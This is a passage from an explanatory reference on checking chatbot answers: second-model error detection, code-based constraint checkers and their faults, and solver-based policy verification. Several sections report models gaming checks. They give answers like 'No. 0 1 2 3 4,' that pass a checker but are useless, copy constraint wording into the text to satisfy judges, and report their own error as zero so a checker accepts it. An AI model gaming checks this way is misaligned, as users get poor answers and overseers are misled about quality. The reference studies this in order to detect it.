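GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and these questions are much harder than a question about a refund policy. They also had only four options, and some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list. Ding ran a smaller, exploratory check on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and found the same overconfidence. Haiku and Sonnet also picked the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than expected by chance.

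*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a medical case study in which models that applied a concept more consistently across related prompts were also more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after accounting for benchmark scores. Training a model to agree with itself might therefore remove the inconsistencies that help reveal errors while leaving the errors in place.

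### Asking a second model

A different model may not share the error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

They used this to build a better detector. A second model reads the first model's answer, and a classifier trained on the second model's activations scores the answer. The detector then takes a weighted average of this score and the score from a similar classifier trained on the first model's activations. On self-consistent errors, adding the second model raised AUROC from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. When the classifiers had been trained on a different set of questions, AUROC rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

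Much of the gain may come from using a stronger model as the reader. In one test, a classifier on the original 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.825, while one on a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.874 alone. Combining the two added only 0.005. But 3-billion-parameter models also helped a little when combined with the original, even though they scored lower than it on their own.

Other studies found far more overlap than 9.6%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree more on wrong answers if they come from the same developer or are more accurate. When two closely related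 Llama models were both wrong, they agreed 97% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices.

These figures are compatible with the 9.6%. The 87% counts only models that were already wrong, and they had only a few wrong options to choose from. Tan and colleagues started from every question that one model consistently got wrong, including those the other model got right, and the answers were free text. Developers want to know how often a second model will miss the first one's error, and the lower figure is closer to that. But it comes from a single pair of models, and the results on accuracy suggest that the overlap could grow as models improve.

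Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the risk. Two models each judge whether a claim is true. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each one accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is what one would expect if the models' errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap. Some worked values show which input matters more:

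| False claims each model accepts | Correlation of errors | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlations in the table using classifiers on the activations of 15 open models. The correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, that share was slightly higher across families. Picking a second model from a different developer therefore seems less useful than picking an accurate one.

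When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' written verdicts, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. The models were judging a fixed list of claims, and the researchers expect that errors may overlap more when one model judges text that another has written, which is what a chatbot's developer would ask the judging model to do.

They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The program shows both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. The share of false claims that both models accept is at least as large as the share of pairs for which this happens.

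The minimum can be far too low. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their verdicts are consistent and the test detects no error. In case B, a model that has learned the wrong limit would accept "The limit is 30 days" and reject "The limit is not 30 days". After the team corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the test detected 30–78% of the shared errors in written verdicts.

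### Which answers reach the second model

Using a second model costs money, so a developer may want to use it only for doubtful answers. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, propose a way to choose those answers. They first trained a neural network to extract as much information as possible from comparisons among one model's answers, and found that the best existing methods performed almost as well. Adding comparisons with a second model's answers improved AUROC by about 0.07–0.10 when the second model was Llama-3-70B.

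Their procedure has two stages:

1. The program samples ten answers from the first model and measures how much they disagree.
2. If they disagree very little, it passes the answer, and if they disagree a lot, it flags it.
3. For anything in between, it samples ten answers from the second model and flags the original answer if the two sets disagree too much.

This keeps most of the benefit with modestly fewer calls to Llama-3-70B. The program still had to call the model for 72–87% of questions to keep 95% of the improvement.

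The procedure also passes self-consistent errors in step 2, before the second model has answered. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that strong agreement doesn't guarantee a true answer. Their rule makes sense for catching the most errors on a fixed budget, but to catch confident errors, the second model should also see at least a sample of the answers on which the first is fully self-consistent.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) targets confident errors more directly. The second model reads the first model's answer instead of generating its own, and the program measures the probability the second model assigns to each word. If the second model assigns a low probability to "30" in the sentence about the time limit, the answer is suspect, however often the first model repeats it.

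Second models also raise many false alarms. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models listed the errors they found in model-written text. When models reviewed their own text, 374 findings were real errors and 1,106 were not, so about 25% were real. Reviewers from other models had 771 real findings and 1,988 false ones, or about 28% real. The groups had different numbers of reviews, so the totals don't show which kind of reviewer catches more errors. Reviewers from other models labeled 70% of their real findings as major or critical, compared with 55% for models reviewing their own text.

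### New questions about key facts

Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, propose ConFactCheck, which checks a model's answer one fact at a time. Their example is the false sentence "Argentina won the World Cup in the years, 1978, 1986 and 2006." The program picks out the key facts, here the country, the competition and the years, and a small model writes a question for each. The original model, or a different one, then answers the questions with little or no randomness. This time it gives the years as 1978, 1986 and 2022, so a judge marks that fact as inconsistent.

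The program also checks facts that match between the summary and the full answer. For each one, it runs a statistical test on the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. If they don't differ significantly from an even spread, the model was probably guessing, so the program flags the fact even though it matched.

In eight comparisons with the best version of SelfCheckGPT, ConFactCheck did better in three, worse in four and the same in one. It made 3.8 calls to the model on average, compared with SelfCheckGPT's 20 samples, and took about 9.5 seconds instead of 13.4 with one of the two models tested. It also shows which fact failed. In one case, a model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it was built in 1952. ConFactCheck flagged the date, which was wrong by more than 60 years. The benchmark scored the flag as a mistake because the question was only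 about the building's name.

For case B, the program might send the model the question "How many days do customers have to return an item?" without its earlier answer. If 30 was a guess, the model might now give another number. If the model had learned 30 from an old version of the policy, it would probably give 30 again, with high confidence. The test for an even spread is unlikely to catch that kind of error, since word probabilities were a poor guide to self-consistent errors in Tan and colleagues' study. Gupta and colleagues didn't test such errors separately. Using a different model to answer the questions should help, but only if that model has learned the right limit.

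An outside text can reveal errors that repeated sampling cannot. To check biographies, Manakul and colleagues replaced SelfCheckGPT's 20 samples with the opening paragraph of each person's Wikipedia article. With a language model as the judge, the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's scores and human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

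## Testing answers against stated constraints with code

A program can also check an answer against the request. In the running example, the customer asked for at most 50 words and a mention of the time limit, and a few lines of code can test for both.

### The steps

1. **Extract.** A developer or a language model lists the constraints in the request.
2. **Write.** Each constraint gets a checker that returns true or false. If code can't decide the matter, a language model judge does.
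3. **Run.** The program gives the answer to every checker.
4. **Combine.** It joins the results with AND, OR, NOT and IF to reach one verdict.

Most requests only need their constraints joined with AND. "Reply in English or Spanish" needs OR, and "If you mention a refund, give the time limit" needs IF. In logic, "IF p THEN q" means "(NOT p) OR q", so an answer that never mentions a refund, such as "Please contact the shop", satisfies the rule. A developer who wants a time limit in every answer would leave out the IF.

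### Checks for the refund answers

In plain pseudocode, the customer's two constraints become:

```
word_count = number of words in the answer
length_ok  = word_count ≤ 50
limit_ok   = the answer contains a number followed by "day" or "days"
pass       = length_ok AND limit_ok
```

| | Words | Time limit found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 29 | 14 days | Pass |
| Case B | 29 | 30 days | Pass |

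Both verdicts are correct. The customer asked for a time limit but didn't say what it should be, and nothing in the request requires the summary to agree with the rest of the answer. A checker would need the shop's policy to fail case B, and it would then be testing facts.

The second checker only roughly tests for what the customer wanted. It rejects "within two weeks", even though that is a time limit, and it accepts "We answer emails within 2 days", which doesn't give a time limit for refunds. Adding weeks and spelled-out numbers to the checker would fix the first error. The second is harder to fix because the code would have to work out what the number refers to.

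### What code can decide

*The Ability of Large Language Models to Evaluate Constraint-Satisfaction in Agent Responses* (Madmoni, Zait and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar procedure for requests with no single right answer, such as a meal plan. It separates objective constraints, such as planning three days of meals without meat, from subjective ones, such as making a song funny, and vague ones, such as keeping a trip short.

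An objective constraint isn't always easy to code. A person can tell whether a meal plan contains meat, but a program would need a list of every meat product. For choosing a method, a more useful question is whether a short program could decide the matter:

| Constraint | Suitable check |
|---|---|
| At most 50 words | Code |
| Includes the word "refund" | Code |
| Is valid JSON, a common data format | Code |
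| Contains no meat dishes | Code with a long word list, or a judge |
| Stays on the topic of refunds | Judge |
| Has a friendly tone | Judge |

Even a word count needs a definition, because "14-day" could be one word or two, and headings may or may not count. A developer should specify these details in the request so that the model and the checker apply the same rule.

Code is most useful where language model judges do badly. Madmoni and colleagues tested eight models as judges of numerical constraints, and most were more accurate when the answer met the constraint than when it broke it. A judge could be misled, for example, by an answer labeled as a 2,000-calorie meal plan whose meals exceed that limit. A code checker avoids this error if it adds up the calories and ignores the label.

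### IFEval and its successors

The method became widely used through IFEval, a benchmark of about 500 prompts, each with at least one constraint that code can verify. Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). They chose code because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and a model judge may be biased or not capable enough.

IFEval has 25 types of constraint, including these:

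| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Keywords | Use the word "replied" at least twice |
| Length | Write at least 400 words |
| Format | Give exactly four bullet points |
| Letter case | Use only capital letters |
| Punctuation | Use no commas |
| Language | Answer only in Korean |

*GAPO* (2025) describes the benchmark's two accuracy measures. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that the model meets, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which it meets every constraint. An answer that meets two of three constraints adds two successes to the instruction-level count but none to the prompt-level count. Both measures have a strict version and a loose version that tolerates common variations in the output.

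By late 2025, strong models were scoring close to the maximum. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured a score of 95.9% for GPT-5 in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They then wrote nine variants of every prompt. Some only changed the wording, while others added a harmless extra requirement or changed the number or the task. GPT-5 passed all ten versions for 78.4% of the prompts.

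Ten versions of a prompt give a model ten chances to fail, so the score had to drop somewhat. But Llama-3.3-70B's results suggest that the changes to the prompts also matter. It scored 92.1% on one attempt at the original prompts, 85.6% when it had to pass the same prompt ten times, and 71.0% when it had to pass all ten versions. A developer who tests a chatbot with one phrasing of each request will probably overestimate how often it meets the constraints.

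Later benchmarks extend the method to harder constraints and other settings. IFBench (2025) adds 58 new types of constraint that code can check. FollowBench (2024) includes constraints on style and situation. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) notes that FollowBench relies on language models as judges.

*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well coding agents follow constraints in 100 software projects, each built over about seven rounds of instructions with an average of 13 constraints per round. Code checks constraints such as keywords and exact counts, and a judge that can inspect the project checks the rest. The best of 11 models, GLM-5.2, met 80.4% of the constraints overall but met every constraint in only 12.7% of rounds.

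Those two figures are compatible. If a model had an independent 80.4% chance of meeting each of 13 constraints, it would meet them all about 6% of the time (0.804¹³ ≈ 0.06). GLM-5.2 did better, presumably because its failures were concentrated in some rounds. When a developer joins many checkers with AND, a low pass rate may just reflect the number of constraints.

### Faults in the checkers

A checker gives the same verdict every time, but the verdict can be consistently wrong. Dong and colleagues reviewed IFEval's prompts and code and found four kinds of fault:

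- **The code was too narrow.** One prompt asked for at least four "#" symbols, but the counter accepted only the letters a to z.
- **The prompt and the checker's settings disagreed.** A prompt asked for the letter "o" at least six times, while the checker required fewer than six.
- **The prompt had a typo.** It asked for exactly six asterisks and then showed seven.
- **The request contradicted itself.** It told the model to repeat a sentence that contained commas and also to use no commas.

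Only a few prompts had such faults, and Dong and colleagues corrected them for their own tests. No answer can satisfy the request about commas, so even a perfect model would fail it. The reversed setting for the letter "o" is worse, because it fails models that follow the prompt and passes models that don't.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, describes the general problem as a mismatch between instruction and verifier, where the verifier tests something the instruction doesn't ask for or rejects a solution the instruction allows. The benchmark addresses this by basing both on the same source. A chatbot's developer could similarly store the number 50 in one place and have the program insert it into both the prompt and the verifier.

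Audits of other checkers mostly found that they were too strict. For *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, a person reviewed 100 cases without seeing the checkers' verdicts. The reviewer disagreed with eight verdicts, all of them rejections of good answers, so the checkers had wrongly rejected 13% of the 61 good answers. None of the 53 passes was wrong, although a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of about 5% among passes.

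*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) compared the verdicts of 19 checkers with labels that people had assigned without seeing those verdicts. One checker had mistaken the line that opens a block of code for a short title. After a fix, 18 of the 19 matched the human labels exactly. The other, which tested whether an answer named at least two sources, wrongly rejected three of 15 answers. Recognizing a named source takes some understanding of the text, so a judge may suit this constraint better.

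Checkers for software show the same pattern. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 defects while building and auditing a benchmark for coding agents. Of these, 24 caused correct work to be rejected and two caused incorrect work to be accepted. In all but one case, the team first blamed the model.

One of the two wrong passes came from a fluid simulation task, where a 134-line program got full marks without simulating anything. It used formulas printed in the instructions and reported its own error as zero, and the checker accepted that number without recalculating it. A checker for chatbot answers would make the same mistake if it accepted "(29 words)" at the end of an answer instead of counting the words.

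The software audit also suggests ways to test a checker before relying on it. One is to follow the instructions exactly and see whether the result passes. Another is to look for several independent solutions that fail in the same way, which may mean the checker is wrong. For the refund example, a developer could write a few good answers in unusual wording and a few bad ones that mention irrelevant numbers, then see which pass.

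Language models can help find and repair faults. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the checkers' code and asked it to find invalid test cases. It caught 2,997 of the 3,000 that another model had deliberately made invalid, although accidental faults may be harder to spot. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) also shows a model which answers a checker wrongly passed or rejected, and asks it to rewrite the checker's code.

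### Checkers written by a model

IFEval's checkers only work for constraints that someone anticipated. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, built a system called NSVIF that writes new checkers for each request. A language model carries out most of the steps:

1. It lists the constraints and writes a logical formula that connects them.
2. It classifies each constraint as a logic constraint, which code can decide, or a semantic one, such as tone or topic.
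3. It writes a Python program for each logic constraint and a short judge prompt for each semantic one.
4. The system runs these checks. If a program crashes, the model gets three attempts to repair it, after which a judge decides that constraint instead.
5. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, combines the results.

The output is a verdict and a list of the constraints that the answer broke.

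To test the system, Su and colleagues created VIFBENCH, a set of 820 English writing tasks with answers and labels. Each task has two to ten constraints, such as a word count, required keywords, section titles and a tone. The answer meets every constraint in 391 tasks and breaks at least one in the other 429.

With GPT-4.1, NSVIF reached an F1 score of 94.8%, compared with 69.1% for a plain GPT-4.1 judge given two examples. F1 here combines the share of good answers that passed with the share of passed answers that were good. The plain judge did only slightly better than a check that passed all 820 answers, which would score 64.6%.

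In the paper, a pass is the positive result, so a wrongly passed answer is a false positive. The table below converts the paper's counts to rates for detecting bad answers. All five methods used GPT-4.1.

| Method | Bad answers passed | Good answers rejected | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 347 | 2 | 19% | 0.5% |
| Judge with an optimized prompt | 41 | 173 | 90% | 44% |
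| Judges that debate | 117 | 60 | 73% | 15% |
| NSVIF with judges instead of code | 81 | 49 | 81% | 13% |
| NSVIF | 23 | 18 | 95% | 5% |

The plain judge passed 347 of the 429 bad answers. Many of them had the right tone and topic but missed the word count, and GPT-4.1 tended to estimate the number of words instead of counting them. A better prompt made the judge much stricter, but the judge then rejected 44% of the good answers.

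The last two rows show most clearly what code adds, because both versions split the request into constraints and use Z3. Replacing judges with code for the logic constraints raised F1 from 84.0% to 94.8%.

All 23 of NSVIF's wrong passes occurred because GPT-4.1 altered the answer while sending it to the checker. The checker correctly found that the altered text met the constraints, but the user would see the original answer. A developer can avoid this by having ordinary code, rather than the model, send the stored answer to the checker.

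Judges caused 16 of the 18 wrong rejections. In 12 cases they misjudged a semantic constraint, and in four they misjudged a logic constraint after the model had failed to write a working program. The model caused the other two, once by inventing a constraint that wasn't in the request and once by altering the answer.

VIFBENCH probably favors checking answers with code. Su and colleagues usually produced bad answers by removing a logic constraint from the prompt, so most bad answers broke a rule that a program can test. They also used Python programs to decide whether an answer met the logic constraints, and checked tone and topic by hand in only a 10% sample. The results are therefore good evidence of how well the system checks word counts and keywords, but provide little evidence of how well it catches a wrong tone.

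NSVIF also depends on a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini, its F1 score was 37.3%, well below the 66.6% of a plain judge using the same model. GPT-4o-mini found all the constraints in 734 of the 820 tasks but misclassified at least one constraint in 508 tasks. For example, it treated a topic as a logic constraint and wrote a program that looked for the word "education", so an essay about schools and teachers could fail. With this model, NSVIF rejected about three quarters of the good answers.

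The full system is also expensive to run. With GPT-4.1, it used about 130 million input tokens to check the 820 answers, 160 times as many as the plain judge. If a chatbot always has the same constraints, a developer can write the checkers once and reuse them. Generating code for each request makes more sense when users set their own constraints.

Separate checkers show what to fix. Su and colleagues took nine tasks that GPT-4.1 had failed and told it which constraints it had broken. It produced a passing answer to every task in fewer than five rounds. When they told it only that the answer had failed, it still hadn't solved three of the tasks after 15 rounds. But feedback won't help if the constraints contradict each other, as in the IFEval prompt about commas, so a system that retries automatically needs a limit.

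### Passing without answering

An answer can meet every constraint without being useful. "Refunds: 14 days" passes both of the customer's checks because it has three words and a time limit, but it leaves out which items qualify.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports extreme examples of poor answers that pass a constraint checker. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro first answered a request with a full explanation, which three model judges rated 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model's whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checker passed it, but the judges gave it 2.00. Among current leading models, those with higher constraint scores on IFBench tended to give lower-quality answers.

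Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what the checkers miss. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the answer. Then:

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x)

The first factor on the right is the chance that the answer meets the constraints, which the checkers measure. The second, which they don't measure, is how likely the answer would be if the request had no constraints. The answer "No. 0 1 2 3 4," scores very high on the first factor and very low on the second.

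Training can make the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues trained small models in five configurations, using only the checkers' verdicts as the reward. The average constraint score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. They then added a bonus for answers that were about as likely as the model's normal responses to the request. The constraint score rose less, to 34.6%, but quality was 4.6. Simply rewarding higher likelihood had failed because the models learned to repeat predictable phrases.

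Constraint scores from public leaderboards need the same caution. According to Yoon and colleagues, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measures instruction following with IFBench's constraint scores alone. A developer who uses checkers can add a judge to assess whether the answer addresses the request.

### Copying the constraint into the answer

A model can also satisfy a content constraint by copying the constraint's wording into the text. If a story must have a happy ending, the model might add "this story has a happy ending" as the last line. A keyword checker would accept this, and a judge might too.

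Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *UNSPECIFIC*, developed a test for this shortcut. A model writes an article of about 500 words that has to meet 39 constraints. GPT-4.1 Mini then summarizes the article to a quarter of its length, and judges check the summary against the same constraints. The summary should still meet a constraint that shaped the whole article, but it will probably leave out a sentence added only to satisfy the judge. Only language models judge whether an article or summary meets a constraint, so this isn't a test of coded checkers.

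The team also changed how the constraints are written. Researchers often have a model extract constraints from one existing article, which can produce very specific demands. For a report on school protests, one constraint required the article to name the Alaska Association of Student Government. A model can meet that by copying the name. Sharma and colleagues instead extracted constraints that two similar articles both satisfied, such as describing the role of student government or community groups. The table shows the share of these broader constraints that three of the nine models met:

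| Model | News, full article | News, summary | Blogs, full article | Blogs, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.2% | 22.7% | 87.2% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 78.5% | 36.1% | 84.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 33.9% | 6.8% | 42.4% | 27.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than GPT-5 Mini on the full articles but worse on the summaries. Across all nine models, summaries of news articles still met about 28% of the constraints that the full articles met, compared with 63% for blogs. News contains more facts, and summaries often leave out the details that satisfy constraints about facts.

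A detail missing from a summary isn't necessarily a sign of cheating, which makes the test hard to interpret. To measure the effect of length, Sharma and colleagues asked two of the models to write a 125-word news article directly. GPT-5 Mini met 41.5% of the constraints in these short articles, 38.5% in its summaries and 80.8% in its full articles, so most of its drop came from a lack of space. Llama-3 8B met 21.3% in short articles but only 6.9% in summaries, which is better evidence that it had met constraints superficially.

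The results also depend on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's news summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 counted 24.2% of the constraints taken from a single article as met, while GPT-5 Nano counted only 7.5%. The benchmark averages the two judges' results, partly because each judge seemed to favor models from its own developer.

Some of the constraints were also too easy to be useful tests. An article that GPT-4.1 Mini wrote without seeing the constraints met more than half of the broader ones, so Sharma and colleagues replaced those with harder ones. A developer can similarly run each checker on answers generated from the request without its constraints. If nearly all pass, the checker will rarely find a violation.

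Checking the summary separately is also useful for a chatbot, and it doesn't always need a judge. Running the time limit checker on the summary alone would flag a summary that omits the limit, which comparisons with the full answer tend to miss. Both summaries in the running example would pass because each gives a number of days. If the developer also required the word "unopened" in the summary, case A would fail and case B would pass.

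## Testing answers against facts and written rules

Checking a constraint on content requires a reference from outside the model. Code can count the words in an answer from the text alone, but to reject an incorrect refund limit of 30 days, it needs the shop's policy, because neither the request nor the answer contains the right number. A database is enough for checking separate facts, but a claim that depends on several conditions has to follow from a set of rules.

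### Questions as sets of constraints

Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, treat a factual question as a list of constraints. A request for a film by a certain director that won a certain award has two. Each constraint k comes with a verifier Vₖ, which takes the answer Y and returns 1 if Y meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

Y is a factual error if and only if Vₖ(Y) = 0 for at least one k.

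A verifier checks a response against a constraint, as a word-count checker does, but it does so by looking up a fact, such as who directed a film. If agreeing with the reference counts as a constraint, a response is correct exactly when it meets every constraint, provided that the reference is right.

Researchers tested Llama-2 models on more than 40,000 prompts from ten datasets, including one about the birth years of basketball players. In a language model, a mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. The words that stated a constraint on the answer, such as the player's name, tended to contribute more when the answer was correct. A classifier trained on this pattern needs access to the model's internals, but it predicted errors about as well as the model's own confidence did, and it could do so halfway through the computation.

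*KITAB* (Abdin, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to lists of books. Each of its 12,989 queries names one of 611 authors and adds one or two constraints. For example, a query might be for books by Toni Morrison first published between 1970 and 1980. Other constraints concern the first or last letter of the title, its number of words, or whether it contains the name of a person or city. The verifiers use records from two public databases, Open Library and Wikidata.

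The table shows GPT-4's results on queries with one added constraint. GPT-4 answered from memory, after listing all the author's books itself, or with the full list in its prompt.

| | From memory | Own list first | Full list supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right author, constraint met | 51% | 49% | 78% |
| Right author, constraint broken | 24% | 19% | 21% |
| Not by the author | 26% | 33% | 0% |
| Correct titles that GPT-4 found | 24% | 26% | 70% |
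| Answers with no errors or omissions | 8% | 8% | 31% |

Giving the model a list of the author's books eliminated books by other authors, but about a fifth of the titles it returned still broke the constraint. Given all of Gabriel García Márquez's books and asked for titles ending in "a", GPT-4 wrongly picked *In Evil Hour* and *Of Love and Other Demons* and missed *Love in the Time of Cholera*. A developer who already has the database would do better to filter it with one line of code, which would get this right.

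These numbers are old, and current models probably do much better. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that models that meet individual constraints 45% of the time may meet all of them in only 12% of cases. Its constraints concern form and structure, so we can infer little from that result about looked-up facts.

### A wrong book with the right first letter

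Abdin and colleagues asked GPT-4 for books with titles starting with "V" by Russell Humke Fitzgibbon, who wrote about Latin American politics. GPT-4 began its list with *Vatican and the Kremlin* and *Vatican in World Politics*. Fitzgibbon wrote neither, but both would pass a check of only the first letter. The database includes a suitable title, *Visual Outline of Latin American History*.

When GPT-4 answered from memory, 41% of the titles it gave for first-letter queries were books by the wrong author, the highest share for any constraint type. Another 50% were correct. Abdin and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong-author books had the right first letter. If they all did, about 45% of the titles that passed a first-letter check would be by the wrong author (0.41 / 0.91).

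A database lookup catches these errors but can also flag genuine books as errors. The researchers searched the web for titles that their database didn't list under the author, and in about 5% of the GPT-4 queries they sampled, at least one of those titles was a genuine book. A program should therefore report an unlisted title as "not found" rather than false. The distinction probably matters most for obscure authors, for whom models invent more titles and databases may have more gaps.

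### Translating a policy into logic

Whether a particular customer gets a refund depends on the item's condition and the date together, so a lookup can't determine it. A developer can have a language model translate the shop's rules into logic, then use a solver, a program that tests logical formulas, to work out what follows from them.

1. **Translate the policy.** A language model turns the written rules into formulas, P. This happens once, in advance.
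2. **Translate the answer.** For each answer, a model separates the stated facts, A, from the claim, C.
3. **Test the facts.** The solver determines whether P and A can both hold. If they can't, the program stops, because anything follows from a contradiction.
4. **Test the claim.** The solver then runs two more tests:
   - C is proved if P, A and not-C cannot all hold.
   - C is refuted if P, A and C cannot all hold.
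   - If neither is the case, C is undecided.

The solver is often Z3, which NSVIF uses to combine its checkers' verdicts. Here it has a larger role because it reasons about the policy itself.

The shop's policy becomes:

refund ⇔ (NOT opened AND days ≤ 14)

The double arrow means that the customer gets a refund if and only if both conditions hold. In every row below, C is the claim that the customer gets a refund.

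| Stated facts (A) | Can P, A and C all hold? | Can P, A and not-C all hold? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: opened, day 10 | No | Yes | Refuted |
| Case B: unopened, day 20 | No | Yes | Refuted |
| Unopened, day 10 | Yes | No | Proved |
| Day 10, condition not stated | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| Unopened, any day up to 30 | Yes | Yes | Undecided |

In case A, the claim requires a refund, but the policy allows one only if the item is unopened. The item is opened according to the stated facts, so the claim, the policy and the facts can't all hold. In case B, a refund requires that the item come back within 14 days, but it came back on day 20. The solver refutes case B even though the summary and the full answer agree, because it checks against the policy.

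In case B, the verdict depends on how the program sets the day. According to the summary, refunds are available on every day up to 30, but a test using only day 10 would mark the claim as proved. If the program leaves the day open, as in the last row, the verdict is undecided, and the solver can return day 20 as a counterexample. A developer who flags every claim that isn't proved would catch the error, unless the translation narrowed "within 30 days" to an early date.

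The fourth row covers the misleading summary "You can get a refund within 14 days", which the earlier checks tend to miss. A logic check can flag it because the solver can't prove the claim without being given the item's condition.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service that works this way. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, November 2025) described the service and reported soundness above 99%. The detailed results below come from a later version by An, Bayless and colleagues.

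Three language models translate each answer separately, and a solver compares the results. By default, the service reports that the translation is ambiguous unless all three agree. Otherwise, it tests the claim against the policy and returns either the rules behind its verdict or a counterexample.

The paper's main example is a park with a $50 entry fee. In the low season, the fee is 75% of that. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the fee in credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of value and come in blocks of five. Using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense". A chatbot tells a senior that $35.40 isn't enough for a low-season visit.

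The solver found a cheaper way to pay by using credits, although Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer valid. That answer seems right when credits are ignored, because the visit then costs ($37.50 × 0.60 + $10) × 1.10 = $35.75. With the lower discount, the fee before tax is $37.50 × 0.75 + $10 = $38.125. The visitor can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9 and pay the other $23.125 in cash, which comes to $32.125, or $35.34 with tax.

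This counterexample depends on how the models translated "the final expense". If the tax applied to the whole fee of $38.125 instead of the money spent, the same payment plan would cost $35.94, which is over budget. The solver does the arithmetic reliably but can't determine which reading the park intended.

### What the 99% measures

An and colleagues define soundness over all decisions:

soundness = 1 − (wrong confirmations / all decisions)

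The test used 377 valid answers and 186 answers that the policy documents didn't support. The team made most of the unsupported answers by removing a condition, negating a claim or merging contradictory conditions. The service judged every answer three times, for 1,689 decisions. It wrongly confirmed an unsupported answer 10 times, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%.

A check that never confirmed anything would have a soundness of 100%. Amazon's checks confirmed only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, or 14.9%. The table counts an answer as flagged unless the method confirmed it, to match the terms used in the rest of this reference.

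| Method | Soundness | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Confirmed answers that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations | 99.4% | 98.2% | 85.1% | 94.4% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 98.4% | 95.2% | 72.0% | 92.2% |
| Judge, three verdicts that must agree | 98.2% | 94.6% | 67.6% | 92.4% |
| One judge with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 91.2% | 45.0% | 92.7% |
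| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 78.9% | 13.7% | 89.2% |

The last column is the relevant one for someone who has just received a confirmed answer, and the methods have similar results there. The judge with extended reasoning was nearly as reliable when it confirmed an answer, and it confirmed almost four times as many answers.

Much of the difference in soundness comes from how rarely Amazon's checks confirm an answer. The judge with extended reasoning confirmed 671 answers, 49 of them wrongly. If a developer kept only a random 179 of those confirmations, as many as Amazon's checks gave, about 13 would be wrong and the judge's soundness would be about 99.2%.

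An and colleagues defend the measure by saying that their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often any request leads to a wrong approval. An unconfirmed answer can go back to the chatbot for revision or to a member of staff. That is reasonable for a bank that fears promising the wrong interest rate, but a shop would have to send most of its correct refund answers to staff.

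Revising answers with the service's feedback can increase the share it confirms. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised that share from 9% to 46%. Because the service judged the revisions itself, part of the rise might come from changes that satisfied it without improving the answers. On the benchmark, a panel of language model judges rejected roughly four in ten of the revised answers that the service had confirmed, although the panel also rejects many good answers. More encouragingly, the service confirmed a revised answer to only one of 14 questions that the documents couldn't answer. The panel confirmed answers to nine of them when it guided the revisions, and three other methods confirmed answers to all 14.

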